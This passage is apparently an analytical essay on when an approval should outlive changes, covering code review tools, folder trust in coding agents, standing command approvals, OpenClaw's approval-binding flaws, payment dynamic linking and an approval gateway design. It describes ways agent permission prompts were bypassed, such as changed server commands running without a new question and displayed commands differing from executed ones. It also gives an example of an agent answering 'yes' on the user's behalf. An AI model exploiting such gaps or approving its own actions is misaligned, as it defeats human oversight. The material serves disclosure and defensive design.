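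Some tools rewrite the commit message whenever they rebase, so under these defaults their users would lose the Code-Review vote every time. Gerrit's developers added a separate class for a trivial rebase with a new message, which a project can include in its copy condition. They kept the existing class unchanged because some projects want a reworded message to prompt a new review.

Copy conditions can also depend on the vote itself. OpenDev, which hosts OpenStack and other open-source projects, copies a Code-Review vote after a trivial rebase, but copies the lowest vote, a -2, after any change, so the objection stays until the reviewer withdraws it. OpenDev never copies test results. When Gerrit doesn't copy a vote, it labels the vote as outdated, notifies the person who uploaded the new patch set, and flags the change for the reviewer to look at again.

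GitLab divides approvals by file instead. A project can have a CODEOWNERS file, which lists the people responsible for each part of the code. With the setting "Remove approvals by Code Owners if their files changed", a new commit cancels only the approvals of people who own the files it changes. Suppose Ben owns the refund settings, Clara owns the customer emails, and they have both approved a merge request that changes the settings and the emails. If Anna then corrects an email, only Clara has to approve again.

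Removing only the approvals of owners whose files changed helps most in projects where many owners must approve. In GitLab's *All configuring Remove approvals by Code Owners if their files changed*, a customer writes that removing every approval works reasonably well if a change needs only one, but that collecting them all again from several owners takes significant effort. The same customer points out that in a project without a CODEOWNERS file, the setting removes nothing, so every approval stays, whatever the new commit contains. An organisation that wants to use the setting everywhere has to find those projects first and give them a different setting.

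The setting can also cancel approvals for code that has not changed. GitLab removes a person's approval as a whole, even if that person approved in more than one role. GitLab's *Use `patch-id` to match CODEOWNER paths for enhanced selective resets* describes someone who approves a database change and can also approve changes to the rest of the application. A later edit outside the database cancels both approvals. It proposes computing a separate patch-id for each owner's files.

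Dividing approvals by file assumes that each owner can judge their own files without considering the others. If Ben approved the higher refund limit only because Clara's email told customers that a second person would check large refunds, a later edit to the email could remove his reason but leave his approval in place.

A rebase can also change who is allowed to approve. GitLab has a setting that stops people from approving a merge request they have added commits to. If somebody else rebases the branch, Git records that person as the committer of the rewritten commits. GitLab's documentation warns that the original committers may then be able to approve work that is partly their own. Comparing diffs can't detect this, since the diff is the same.

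### The same diff on a changed base

The main objection to this view is that a diff describes a change to a particular starting version, and the same lines can behave differently in another. Programmers call it a semantic conflict when two changes merge cleanly but together break the program. This differs from a textual conflict, in which two people have edited the same lines and Git stops until somebody chooses between them.

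Anna's original commit, with the limit at 5000 cents, can run into one. While it waits, Clara merges a change that makes the whole program count in euros instead of cents. She converts every stored amount, but `second_signature_above = 0` stays the same because zero cents is zero euros. She doesn't change the neighbouring lines either, so Anna then rebases without a conflict. Her commit still replaces 0 with 5000, so all three methods keep Ben's approval. The shop now pays refunds of up to 5,000 euros on one signature.

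On the strict view, Ben should have had to approve again, and he might then have remembered Clara's change. But his screen would have shown the same line as before, with no sign that the unit had changed. If Anna had not updated her branch, he would not have been asked to approve again at all. Git would have combined her branch with the main branch during the merge and produced the same faulty program. Her commit's hash would not have changed, so even a gate that compares hashes would have accepted the old approval. Cancelling approvals after a rebase therefore catches a semantic conflict only if the author happens to update the branch and the reviewer knows what else has changed.

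The objection is stronger when somebody moves a change to a different branch. A fix that is right for the current version of the shop may be wrong for last year's version, which the shop still runs in some countries. GitLab's *"Remove approvals by Code Owners if their files changed" does not apply when target branch is changed* reports that the owner-specific setting kept owners' approvals after such a move, but the setting that removes all approvals cancelled them. The person who filed the report considers it a fault that the owners' approvals were kept. That seems right, and it fits SLSA's rule that an approval holds for one context.

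An agent's proposed action can go wrong in the same way when the records or permissions around it change, and often there are no tests to rerun.

### What tests and merge queues repair

The usual way to handle a semantic conflict is to keep the human approval and rerun the tests on the merged result, and Gerrit's defaults for the two labels have this effect. Testing catches some conflicts easily. If Clara had renamed a function while Anna was adding a call to it under the old name, the merged program would fail as soon as a test reached that call.

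The change from cents to euros is harder to catch. Suppose Anna's pull request includes a test of her new limit, which checks that a refund of 6000 cents needs two signatures and a refund of 4000 cents needs only one. After Clara's change, the same numbers mean 6,000 and 4,000 euros, but the test still passes because 6000 is still above the limit and 4000 is still below it. Only a test that started from an order priced at 60 euros and followed the refund through to payment would fail, and the shop may not have one.

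The timing of the tests also matters. If Anna's and Clara's pull requests each passed their tests against Monday's main branch, no test has run on the two changes together, even if the shop has a test that would fail. A team can require every branch to be up to date with the main branch before merging, but each merge then forces all the other authors to update their branches and wait for the tests again. In a busy project, they may never catch up.

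A merge queue lines up approved pull requests and builds a temporary version for each, containing the current main branch, the pull requests ahead of it, and the pull request itself. The required tests run on that version, and the queue merges it only if they pass. If they fail, the pull request leaves the queue, and the ones behind it must be tested again without it. If the failed pull request is part of a stack, GitHub also removes the ones above it, since they build on it. Because the tested version is the one that reaches the main branch, the code can't change between testing and merging.

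A merge queue runs only the tests that exist, and it doesn't check whether the reviewer's reasons for approving still hold. When another team opened the refund page to customers in the earlier example, both changes worked as intended, so every test might have passed. For the queue to block the combination, somebody would have had to write the reviewer's reason as a test, such as one that fails if a customer can get a refund without a staff signature. The queue also doesn't make a stale approval valid. If a project keeps approvals after any change, the queue will merge unreviewed code that passes the tests.

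Merging tools can also weaken the rules on approval. Graphite may rebase a pull request while merging it, and GitHub's dismissal setting could then cancel the approval mid-merge. Graphite's *Configure GitHub Repository Settings* therefore tells customers to turn off that setting, along with the rule that someone other than the pusher must approve the most recent push. Graphite offers an optional program to replace the dismissal setting, and teams that don't use it have no automatic dismissal. It lists no replacement for the rule about the most recent push, so Ben could again change Anna's branch and be the only one to approve the result.

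### Copy conditions that copy too much

Under this view, someone has to write rules for which approvals survive a change, and those rules can be wrong. In Gerrit, projects write them as copy conditions, which are short expressions joined by operators such as "or". The condition `changekind:REWORK` matches every change, though its name suggests only one class. Gerrit treats the other classes as milder forms of rework, so an administrator who adds this condition to the Code-Review label makes every vote permanent. Another condition copies votes if the new patch set touches the same files as the old one, even if the contents of those files have changed.

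A condition can also exempt uploads by members of a certain group. Gerrit advises identifying the group by its permanent identifier rather than its name, because if the group is renamed, a different group that later takes the old name would inherit the exemption. Unix path names have the same weakness, since a path can later refer to a different file.

*GerriScary*, published by the security company Tenable in June 2025, reports that misconfigured copy conditions in at least 18 Google projects, including ChromiumOS, let approvals carry over to new patch sets containing code that no reviewer had approved. Google changed the copy conditions in those projects so that new patch sets need fresh review and verification. The ChromiumOS team also now lets only trusted contributors upload new patch sets to other people's changes.

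SecurityWeek's *Gerrit Misconfiguration Exposed Google Projects to Malicious Code Injection* reports that Google rated the problem medium severity and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. Tenable suspects that the projects made the mistake because copy conditions are complicated to write and understand. Gerrit's default condition for Code-Review would not have copied votes to altered code, so the failure is evidence against the projects' settings more than against the idea of comparing content. It still supports the strict rule, because that rule has no exceptions to misconfigure.

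## The view that approval is lasting trust in an author, a folder or a kind of command

On the third view, reviewers often want an approval to stay valid after the content changes. A reviewer who has read most of a change and knows its author may be happy to leave the last corrections to them. The approval then rests partly on the reviewer's confidence in the author, which another commit from the same author doesn't reduce. Users of AI agents make a similar choice when they tell an agent to trust a project's folder or to run a certain kind of command without asking again.

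### Approving with small requests

Phabricator, an open-source code review tool, keeps a change approved by default when its author updates it, a behaviour its developers call sticky. The *Differential User Guide* gives the example of a reviewer who accepts a change but asks the author to document a function and correct a few typos. If uploading the corrections cancelled the approval, the author would have to wait for the reviewer again and might prefer not to upload them. With a sticky approval, the author uploads them with a short note, and the reviewer can choose whether to check them later. An author who finds a real bug at this stage can still request another review.

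The guide warns that some authors will abuse this by making sweeping changes as soon as they have an approval, and recommends telling them to stop. It also points out that, without additional enforcement, an author could change the code unseen just before pushing it. That is a fair point where authors push finished code from their own computers, because cancelling an approval on the review page wouldn't stop the push. The point is much weaker on a site such as GitHub, where the server can refuse to merge.

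A maintainer of osquery, an open-source program for inspecting computers with database queries, used the project's public chat to make a similar case against GitHub's dismissal setting. The maintainer often approves a colleague's pull request while suggesting minor changes. When the colleague makes those changes, GitHub dismisses the approval and blocks the merge. The maintainer said the risk without the setting is that the colleague might ignore the suggestions, which would be acceptable because the maintainer had approved the code knowing it would be fine either way.

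This leaves out the more serious possibility that the new commit does something else. If Ben approves the 50-euro limit and asks Anna to correct a spelling mistake, he is trusting her only with the spelling. A sticky approval would also cover raising the limit to 500 euros in the same commit. This matters even if Anna raised the limit in good faith.

Phabricator's developers gradually gave its users more choice. epriestley (2014), the lead developer, added a setting that turns off sticky approval for a whole installation. A later change, Phabricator's *Allow custom actions in Differential to explicitly override "accept" stickiness*, lets an installation offer a separate kind of acceptance that lapses at the next update. This seems better than a single rule, because reviewers usually know whether they are approving these exact lines or trusting the author with the rest. But the developers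 described the change as a hack and didn't want most such options switched on by default. Phorge's *Differential User Guide*, from the community project that continues Phabricator, still recommends sticky approval in the same words.

### Wikimedia's argument about trust

Developers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, debated sticky approval while considering Phabricator as a replacement for Gerrit. One of them had tested what happens when an author gets a harmless change accepted and then uploads a version with a harmful part. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the new version was still marked as accepted. When the developer downloaded it, the commit message named the reviewer, who had never seen the harmful part.

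In the Wikimedia Phabricator discussion *Uploading a new Differential Revision does not reset "Accept" states* (2014), a supporter of sticky approval argued that only people with the right to push could alter a change after it was accepted. "We trust people with commit rights. Period," the supporter wrote, adding that the project should take those rights away from anyone it couldn't trust to review changes before committing them.

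An opponent replied that trusted programmers make mistakes too. Somebody occasionally botched a rebase or misapplied a reviewer's recommendation, and Gerrit's rules made it clear who was responsible. The opponent also thought that sticky approval would weaken the incentive to review. A formal vote takes effort and puts the reviewer's reputation at risk, so reviewers have less reason to cast one if somebody can change the code afterward and keep the approval.

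The point about mistakes is stronger, because trusting an author's intentions does not prevent a bad rebase. The point about incentives is plausible, but nobody in the discussion offered evidence for it. Another participant noted that Phabricator could flag certain changes for further review after the push. That may be enough for a faulty web page, which a team can correct the next day, but it is less useful for a refund the shop has already paid.

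The developers declined to change the behaviour. They had also found that switching sticky approval off didn't entirely solve the problem, because the commit message still named the reviewer even though the review page no longer counted the old approval.

### Trusting a folder and its later contents

People who use a coding agent often trust a folder instead of an author. A project's folder may contain settings for the agent, and some of them start programs. Many concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that provides such tools. If the server runs on the programmer's own computer, the settings give its name and the command that starts it. The online shop's project might list a server called "orders", which lets an agent look up test orders.

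Since opening a project can start programs in this way, an agent may first ask whether the person trusts the folder. *Trusted Folders* describes how Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, does this. The person can trust the folder, trust its parent folder and everything under it, or refuse. If they refuse, Gemini CLI ignores the project's settings and doesn't connect to any MCP servers. It saves the answer and asks only once per folder. The feature is off by default.

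A good argument for letting that one answer cover later changes is that working on a project already means running its code. A programmer who downloads colleagues' latest commits and runs the tests executes whatever those commits contain, normally without being asked to approve it. A new question about the agent's settings would cover only one of the many ways the project's files can run programs. The programmer's protection in all of these cases is that somebody reviewed the commits before they reached the main branch.

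According to *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by the security company Adversa AI, Anthropic takes this position and treats the trust dialog as the security boundary for all of a project's settings. Anthropic considers it a flaw if a server starts before the person has answered the dialog, and it fixed one such case in 2025. If the server starts after the person accepts, Anthropic considers the boundary to have worked as intended, because the person agreed to the full configuration.

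### The 2026 dispute over changed settings

In February 2026, the security company Mindgard reported to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that their agents kept trusting a folder after its settings had changed. At the shop, Ben might trust the project in January, when the command for "orders" starts a harmless program. If someone changes the command in July, then the next time Ben downloads the latest commits and starts his agent, it runs the new command without asking him. All three companies closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability. The table gives their reasons and the replies in Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*.

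| Agent | How the company closed the report | The company's reason | Mindgard's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Informative | Trusting a project includes its future contents, and users should rely on pull requests and code review | A reviewer can miss one changed word among forty files, or may not know that it starts a program |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Informational | The user had already trusted the project, and asking after every change could cause approval fatigue | These settings rarely change, so most users would see no question in an ordinary week |
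| Gemini CLI (Google) | Won't fix, intended behaviour | Trust belongs to the folder | The dialog doesn't tell users that they are accepting every later change by every later contributor |

Anthropic's reason depends on the approval gates described in earlier sections, because the agent's user is relying on a review that the project's own settings may let people bypass. If the shop's project keeps approvals after a push, Anna can get a pull request approved, change the command for "orders" and merge it. Every colleague who has trusted the folder then runs a command that no reviewer saw.

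Code review also can't protect the reviewer during the review. To try out Anna's pull request, Clara may switch her copy of the project to Anna's branch. The folder is the same, so her agent still trusts it. If she starts the agent, it can load settings from a branch nobody has approved. An attentive reviewer would read the settings files first, but Anthropic's argument depends on the review being over before the agent loads them.

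A team that wants to rely on review can at least make changes to these files harder to miss. Adversa AI recommends an automatic check that fails whenever a pull request adds or changes the file that lists MCP servers. It also says a person should review such files before any automated job runs what they refer to. GitLab and GitHub allow a team to make one person the owner of the file, which would have a similar effect.

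Mindgard's point about consent is also hard to answer. Adversa AI argues that the dialog doesn't explain the boundary, though it doesn't dispute Anthropic's right to choose it. Before version 2.1, Claude Code warned that a project's list of MCP servers could execute code, and it let the user trust the folder with those servers disabled. The later dialog reads, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" It adds that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here", although an MCP server can reach any file the user can. The highlighted answer was yes in the version Adversa AI examined.

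Some other agents give more information. Adversa AI found that Gemini CLI lists a project's MCP servers in its dialog, and that the command-line version of Cursor, another coding agent, warns about them without listing them. GitHub's Copilot CLI doesn't mention them. With a list, people can see more of what they are accepting today, but not what the folder will contain later.

The people who can change the folder also vary over time. Mindgard gives the example of a contractor who joins in July and benefits from trust that a colleague granted in January. A Phabricator reviewer trusts a particular author to finish a particular change, whereas trusting a folder means trusting everyone who can add commits to it, including people the user has never heard of. A project's administrators can take away an untrustworthy colleague's rights, as the Wikimedia developer proposed, but someone who merely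 uses the project can only stop trusting the whole folder.

OpenAI objects to the number of questions users would face, including overlapping requests if several programming tools each asked about the same changed file. Mindgard accepts that the overlap is a real coordination problem but doesn't think it justifies skipping the check. Mindgard's claim that settings rarely change is reasonable for a finished configuration, though it gives no measurements. Evidence on approval fatigue would matter only if the questions were frequent.

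### Cursor's repair and VS Code's reversal

Mindgard's best precedent is a flaw in the code editor Cursor. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor asked for approval when it first encountered an MCP server and then recorded the approval under the server's name. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.) Like the file behind a Unix path name, the command behind the server's name could later be changed, and Cursor then ran the new command without asking, each time the user opened the project.

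The researchers reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a corrected version on 29 July. In their tests of that version, any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, triggered a new approval request. Cursor had adopted the strict view for this setting, although it meant occasionally asking users to approve changes that made no difference.

The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) reports a high severity score of 7.2 out of 10 for the flaw. It also quotes Cursor's advisory, which describes an attacker changing an "already trusted" configuration file in a shared project. Half a year later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google declined to treat much the same sequence as a vulnerability. The difference may partly reflect what the user had approved. Cursor's users had approved a particular server, so running a different command plainly went beyond their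 decision, but it is much less clear what a person who trusts a whole folder has agreed to.

Mindgard's second precedent, Microsoft's code editor VS Code, no longer holds as described. Mindgard cites it as a product that asks again when a server's configuration changes. In June 2026, VS Code's documentation still described this confirmation, with an exception for users who start a server directly from the settings file. By December 2026, VS Code's security guide said that trusting a project also trusts the servers in its settings, which can then start without a separate question. The guide advises reading the settings, including changes made by other people, before trusting a project. Microsoft has therefore moved towards the position that Mindgard was criticising, at least for project-defined servers. Servers from other sources may still have their own trust prompt.

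Mindgard's comparison with GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, is also weaker than it looks. GitHub can require a maintainer's approval before it runs jobs for an outsider's pull request, and it warns maintainers to look closely at any change to the files that define those jobs. But once a maintainer has merged such a change, GitHub normally runs the new jobs without asking for approval again. This is closer to Anthropic's reliance on code review than to asking every user again on their own computer.

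### Checking the settings at each start

Mindgard proposes tying a user's trust to the contents of the settings as well as to the folder. When the user first trusts the folder, the agent computes a digest of every settings file that can start a program, and of any scripts those files refer to, and stores the digests with the record of trust. Each time it starts, it recomputes the digests and asks the user again only if one has changed, showing the old and new text and who committed the change. If the user agrees, the agent stores the new digest, and if they refuse, it doesn't run the changed settings.

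In the shop's case, Ben would learn in July that the contractor had changed the command for "orders", and he could ask why before his agent ran it. He would see the one changed line on its own, while the pull request's reviewer may have seen it among forty files.

Two of the three agents now do this for hooks, the scripts that an agent runs at fixed points in its work. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex records trust against the hash of each hook's definition, marks new or changed hooks for review, and skips them until the user trusts them. Hooks managed by an organisation's administrators are exempt, and an option turns the check off for automated runs. Gemini CLI treats a project's hook as new and untrusted if its name or command changes, for example when the user downloads new commits, and warns the user before running it.

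These checks don't yet cover the disputed settings. Codex began hashing hooks in version 0.129.0, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026). In Datadog's tests, published in August, Codex still started a project's MCP servers as soon as the user trusted the folder, without a second review. Claude Code had no equivalent check for hooks, though in interactive sessions it does ask users to approve the MCP servers in a project's shared settings file. Anthropic's documentation lists a command that withdraws that approval by resetting the project's choices, but its description of project approvals doesn't mention asking users again when an approved server's command changes.

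Datadog Security Labs notes that the hash in Codex covers the definition of a hook but not the contents of the scripts it refers to. The definition may contain only an instruction to run a certain file, so anyone who edits that file changes what runs without changing the hash. Hossen's deployment file has the same weakness. Mindgard's proposal would cover the scripts too, but that makes its claim that questions would be rare harder to defend. If the shop's programmers wrote the "orders" server themselves and are still improving it, its script may change every day, and each programmer would have to approve everyone else's edits on their own computer.

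It is also hard to list every setting that can start a program. Datadog Security Labs found that a project could use an ordinary-looking Claude Code setting, without a hook or MCP server, to make the agent run a program from the project's folder instead of Git. Any program can let its settings start other programs, so a fixed list of dangerous settings will always be incomplete. Datadog recommends treating a decision to trust a project like a decision to run its code, and opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that holds no sensitive passwords or keys. Such an environment limits the harm from a change the digests miss, but few people would use one for the project they work on every day.

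Comparing digests at each start is still worth doing for the short files that name programs. It would have caught the changes to server commands that Mindgard reported, and users would be asked a question only when those files change. For the rest of the folder, the vendors are right that people who work on a project trust its later contents whether or not an agent asks them.

### Standing approvals for commands

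A person can also trust a kind of command. Suppose Anna's agent asks to run `git push origin refund-limit`, which uploads her branch to the shop's project, and she tells it not to ask again. The scope of her approval depends on what the agent stores. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists how several agents match later actions against a stored approval. The last column of the table applies the paper's categories to Anna's command.

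| What the approval matches | Agent | What can run without another question |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the tool | Goose | Any command at all, if the tool is the one that runs commands |
| The program at the start of the command | Gemini CLI | Any Git command, including one that discards Anna's unsaved work |
| The opening words of the command | Codex | Any command that begins with the stored words; if these are `git push`, that includes overwriting a colleague's branch |
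| The exact command | OpenCode | Only this command, which uploads whatever commits her branch contains by then |

The broader approvals let through commands that Anna had no reason to think about when she answered. Git commands can discard work or upload it, for example, and those actions have little in common. Matching a command's opening words is safer if the stored part is long enough to specify what matters, but the words that follow can still change the command's effect. The pattern `npm test *`, which Claude Code offers in its permission prompt, accepts anything after the first two words.

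Even approval of an exact command doesn't fix the content that the command uploads. Anna may have approved the command when her branch set the limit at 50 euros, but the same command will also upload the version with a 500-euro limit. Tying each approval to one command and its content requires an additional mechanism, which a standing approval is meant to avoid.

For some commands this is a sensible trade-off. Anna wants her agent to edit the code, run the tests, read the errors and try again. If her approval of `npm test` were bound to the project's contents, the agent's next edit would cancel it, and she would have to approve the command again before every new attempt. She doesn't need to judge each version before testing it, because the test is meant to find out whether it works. Her trust is reasonable as long as the tests can't do much damage. A sandbox, which limits the files and network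 addresses a command can reach, can provide some of that assurance, and it keeps working when the code changes.

The same approval is riskier once Anna has moved on to another task or project. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on agents succeed more often when approvals from earlier tasks are still in force. Someone who approves a command while fixing refunds is unlikely to remember doing so a month later, when the agent is reading files from a stranger's project.

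VS Code's security guide recommends that users approve an action just once when in doubt, and save an approval only if they mean to permit matching calls in future. It also warns that an approval saved "in this Session" may last longer than people expect. Closing the window doesn't withdraw it, and it can take effect again when the user resumes the session. To end it, the user has to remove it from the saved approvals.

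## What an approval of an agent's action has to fix in place

Even when a person reviews each of an agent's requests separately instead of granting a standing approval, each approval covers several things. A command has a program, arguments, a folder to run in and usually some files to read, and any of these may change before it runs. If an approval is to lapse when the action changes, someone must first define which differences make it a different action. Code reviewers can compare Git commits and diffs, but agent actions have no common unit of that kind. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) observes that publishing data outside a company may be a typed command in one agent system, a tool call in another and a step in a hosted session in a third. The same typed command can also do different things on different days.

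### OpenClaw's approvals, repair by repair

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Its central program, the gateway, can also run commands on other machines, known as nodes, and can ask a person to approve each command first. In 2026 its developers published several security advisories about commands that could differ from what the person had approved.

Clara, at the online shop, might use OpenClaw for the monthly accounts. OpenClaw asks to run `sh ./report.sh`. The program `sh` runs the commands in a file, and those in `report.sh` add up the month's refunds. Clara approves the request.

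An approval should at least fix which program starts, and early versions of OpenClaw didn't guarantee that. An operating system receives a command as a list, with the program first and its arguments after it. OpenClaw turned the list into a line of text for the prompt and later used that text to recognise the approved command. It trimmed spaces from the items in the text but ran the untrimmed list, so the program that started could differ from the one in the prompt. GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026), named after the flaw's number in a public catalogue, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. Version 2026.2.25 corrected it. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, an approval on a node now covers the exact list and, where applicable, the location of the program file.

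OpenClaw's maintainers accepted a report that the command displayed for approval could differ from the command executed. They could have dismissed it, because OpenClaw doesn't promise to protect users of a shared gateway from one another. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25123* reproduces their explanation that such a mismatch breaks the approval itself.

The next gap was the environment, a set of named settings that a program inherits when it starts. These settings can change what the program does, and one of them, for example, makes Git start another program. Corgea's *OpenClaw Node system.run approval context-binding weakness in approval-enabled host=node flows* describes how someone could reuse an approved request with different settings. Since the fix, OpenClaw has stored a record of the arguments, the working folder, the agent and session, and a digest of the environment with each approval.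 It refuses to run the command if the record is missing or any part of it differs. The developers also removed an older, looser comparison for approvals without such a record. They rated the flaw as medium because most people who run OpenClaw alone on one machine don't depend on this feature.

Even with all of that fixed in place, `sh ./report.sh` only names a file, and somebody can rewrite the file after Clara approves the command. The repair took two attempts, according to GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026). On 7 March the developers made OpenClaw bind each approval to the script's contents, for shell scripts and scripts for a few other programs. A maintainer's review the next day found that scripts for Bun and Deno, which run JavaScript, were still unprotected, and a second repair followed on 9 March. OpenClaw now takes a snapshot of the script when it prepares the approval and won't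 run the command if the file has changed since.

Other script runners were still affected. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), published on 13 March in a database of flaws in open-source software, named two more, tsx and jiti. OpenClaw could find the scripts only for a fixed list of programs. For any other program it took no snapshot, so it had nothing to compare and skipped the final check. Clara's approval would have covered the script's contents if the command began with `sh`, but not if it began with `tsx`.

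### Why OpenClaw refuses a command it cannot bind

Version 2026.3.11 changed how OpenClaw handles programs missing from the list, rather than just adding the two names and waiting for the next report. If a command that needs approval runs a script, and OpenClaw can't identify exactly one local file to bind, it refuses the command, which engineers call failing closed.

The list can never be complete, because anyone can write a new script runner. When an entry was missing, the old rule let unreviewed code run under a valid approval, and nobody was likely to notice. The new rule blocks the command instead. The command may be harmless, but the person who wanted it will probably complain, and the developers can then decide how to support it.

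OpenClaw's *Exec approvals advanced* says that OpenClaw looks inside common package-manager commands and accepts those that lead to one file. An ordinary command such as `npm test` may start several programs, so OpenClaw would presumably refuse it.

The binding also covers only one file, so if `report.sh` loads a second script, Clara's approval doesn't extend to it. OpenClaw's documentation calls file binding "best-effort" and says it doesn't model everything a script runner might load.

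More gaps appeared after March. BusyBox and Toybox each pack many small tools into one program file, so knowing which file will start doesn't tell you which tool will run. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-43530* reports that OpenClaw's approvals could leave this unclear until version 2026.4.12. GitLab's *GHSA-2j8v-hwgc-x698* (2026) describes a flaw in how OpenClaw handled commands started through a shell, a program that interprets typed commands. OpenClaw built the list of arguments once for the approval and again for execution, and the two lists could differ. Corgea's *OpenClaw* describes a similar flaw, in which OpenClaw could read combined shell options one way when asking for approval and another when running the command. The trimmed spaces were an earlier case of the same mistake. Two interpretations of one request may disagree, so it is safer to interpret the request once, store the result and run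 what was stored.

The last gap was in the prompt, where OpenClaw showed the approver a shortened version of very long commands but ran the full ones. GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026) rates this 8 out of 10, and version 2026.5.18 fixed it. Nothing had changed after the decision, so a digest of the full command would have matched at every step, even though the approver had read only the beginning. The text the approver can see, the text the approval covers and the text that runs therefore all have to be the same.

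### Two findings in other agents

OpenClaw's public record is unusually detailed, but other agents have had similar gaps. Wiz's *GhostApproval* (July 2026) found that six coding assistants could write to a different file from the one the user thought they were approving. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their products, while Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the reports but had not released a fix when Wiz published. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. It later told Wiz that Claude Code had warned about such files since version 2.1.32, released nine days before the report, although Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected.

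Wiz's reply to Anthropic's argument is that consent requires accurate information, which is right for a prompt about a particular edit. Approving a prompt that names one file isn't consent to write to another, regardless of what the person accepted by trusting the folder.

A recorded commit hash protects users only if a program compares it with the code that is about to run. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that four coding agents requested the reviewed version of an add-on by its commit hash but never checked that they had received it. The fix is to check after the download that the files come from the approved commit, and to stop the installation if they don't. Anthropic and OpenAI released fixes for Claude Code and Codex. By 21 September, Microsoft had not fixed GitHub Copilot, and Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program.

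### Dynamic linking in payment law

Banks had already faced this problem with online payments. A customer who confirms a payment with a code from their phone might type the code into a fraudulent page. If the code worked for any payment, the fraudster could use it to send a different sum to a different account. European payment rules from 2018 therefore require dynamic linking, which ties each code to one payment.

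*Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication* sets out four conditions. The payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both. The code the payment provider accepts must correspond to the amount and payee the payer originally agreed to. Any change to either one invalidates the code. If Clara confirms 80 euros to a supplier and the payment becomes 800 euros, the provider must reject her code, even if she typed it correctly seconds earlier.

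The rules don't prescribe a technology, though the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mention one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible foundations. The rules also don't specify how to identify the payee. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has said that the account number (IBAN) is one way. The choice matters because people read the payee's name, but the bank sends the money to an account number, and two accounts can share a name.

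Dynamic linking applies the strict view to two fields, the amount and the payee. It works well because these account for most of the harm a fraudulent payment can do. Most agent actions have no such short list of fields. An email may be harmful because of its text, an attachment or a hidden extra recipient, and a command may be harmful because of a single option.

### Seven properties of an approval

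Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, extend dynamic linking to every argument of a tool call. They argue that approving an agent's action works like the second factor in a login, such as a code sent to a phone, only if someone who takes over the agent still can't produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs. They divide this standard into seven properties. The table applies each one to an agent that asks Clara to approve a supplier's invoice for 80 euros.

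| Property | What it requires | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent independence | Nothing under the agent's control can produce, read or answer the approval | The agent answers "yes" in the chat on Clara's behalf |
| Effect binding | Only the action whose digest the approver signed can run | The amount becomes 800 euros |
| Freshness and single use | The approval expires and works once | The supplier receives 80 euros twice |
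| Trusted rendering | Trusted software writes the prompt from the action itself, and different actions look different | The prompt mentions the usual supplier, but the money goes elsewhere |
| Non-repudiation | An outsider can check the approver's signature | The shop can't show an auditor that Clara's key signed the payment |
| Scope integrity | A standing approval covers only the approved values, apart from fields it frees within limits | An approval for one supplier's invoices pays another supplier |
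| Flood resistance | The system limits how many requests an agent can make | Clara accepts the twentieth request to make them stop |

Other sources propose some of the same properties. In teaching slides from UT Austin, an approval expires after 15 minutes and includes a number that works only once. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual proposal that the IETF, the internet standards body, hasn't adopted, specifies a signed approval record that other organisations could check outside the system that produced it.

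### From the tool call to a single execution

To test the properties, Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway named Agent Step-Up (ASU). Step-up authentication is an extra check for risky actions. The gateway runs on a separate computer that the agent can't reach into. It holds the passwords needed to make payments or send email, and the agent can act only by sending it a tool call.

The gateway first rewrites the call in a standard form. It makes file paths complete, puts email addresses in lower case, and gives each argument a declared type. For tools with a defined list of arguments, it refuses any argument that isn't on the list. It also records the user, the session and an expiry time. The agent may attach an explanation, but the explanation stays outside the standard form. Leaving out the user, session and times, Clara's payment might look like this:

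`{"account":"SUPPLIER-7","amount":"80.00","currency":"EUR","tool":"pay"}`

The fields always appear in the same order and notation, so two requests with the same content produce the same text. *Faramesh* (2026) also proposes a standard form in which equivalent actions become identical. In this respect the design follows the second view, under which an approval should lapse only when the content changes. If the agent had listed the currency before the amount, Clara's approval would still apply.

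The gateway then computes a digest *h* of this text with the SHA-256 hash function. It uses its policy to decide whether to allow the action, refuse it or ask a human for approval. If it has to ask, the gateway stores the standard form and gives the agent only an identifier for the pending request.

Clara opens the approval page on her phone. The gateway sends the page without passing it through the agent, and builds the card on it from the stored form. The card's title names every recipient, and each value appears in quotation marks with its type. The card also makes invisible characters visible and marks truncated text. Argument names chosen by the agent appear in a separate section so they can't be mistaken for the card's own headings. The agent's explanation is collapsed under a label that marks it as untrusted.

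If Clara accepts, her phone signs with a passkey, a secret key that stays on the device and has a public counterpart for checking signatures. The phone signs a second digest,

*c* = SHA-256(*h*, request identifier, one-time number, standing approval),

where the last item is empty unless Clara has ticked a box to allow similar actions. The signature therefore belongs to this payment and this request.

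When the agent comes back with the identifier, the gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored payment. The gateway marks the approval in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous attempts can't both succeed.

Now suppose the agent returns with the identifier and a changed request:

`{"account":"SUPPLIER-7","amount":"800.00","currency":"EUR","tool":"pay"}`

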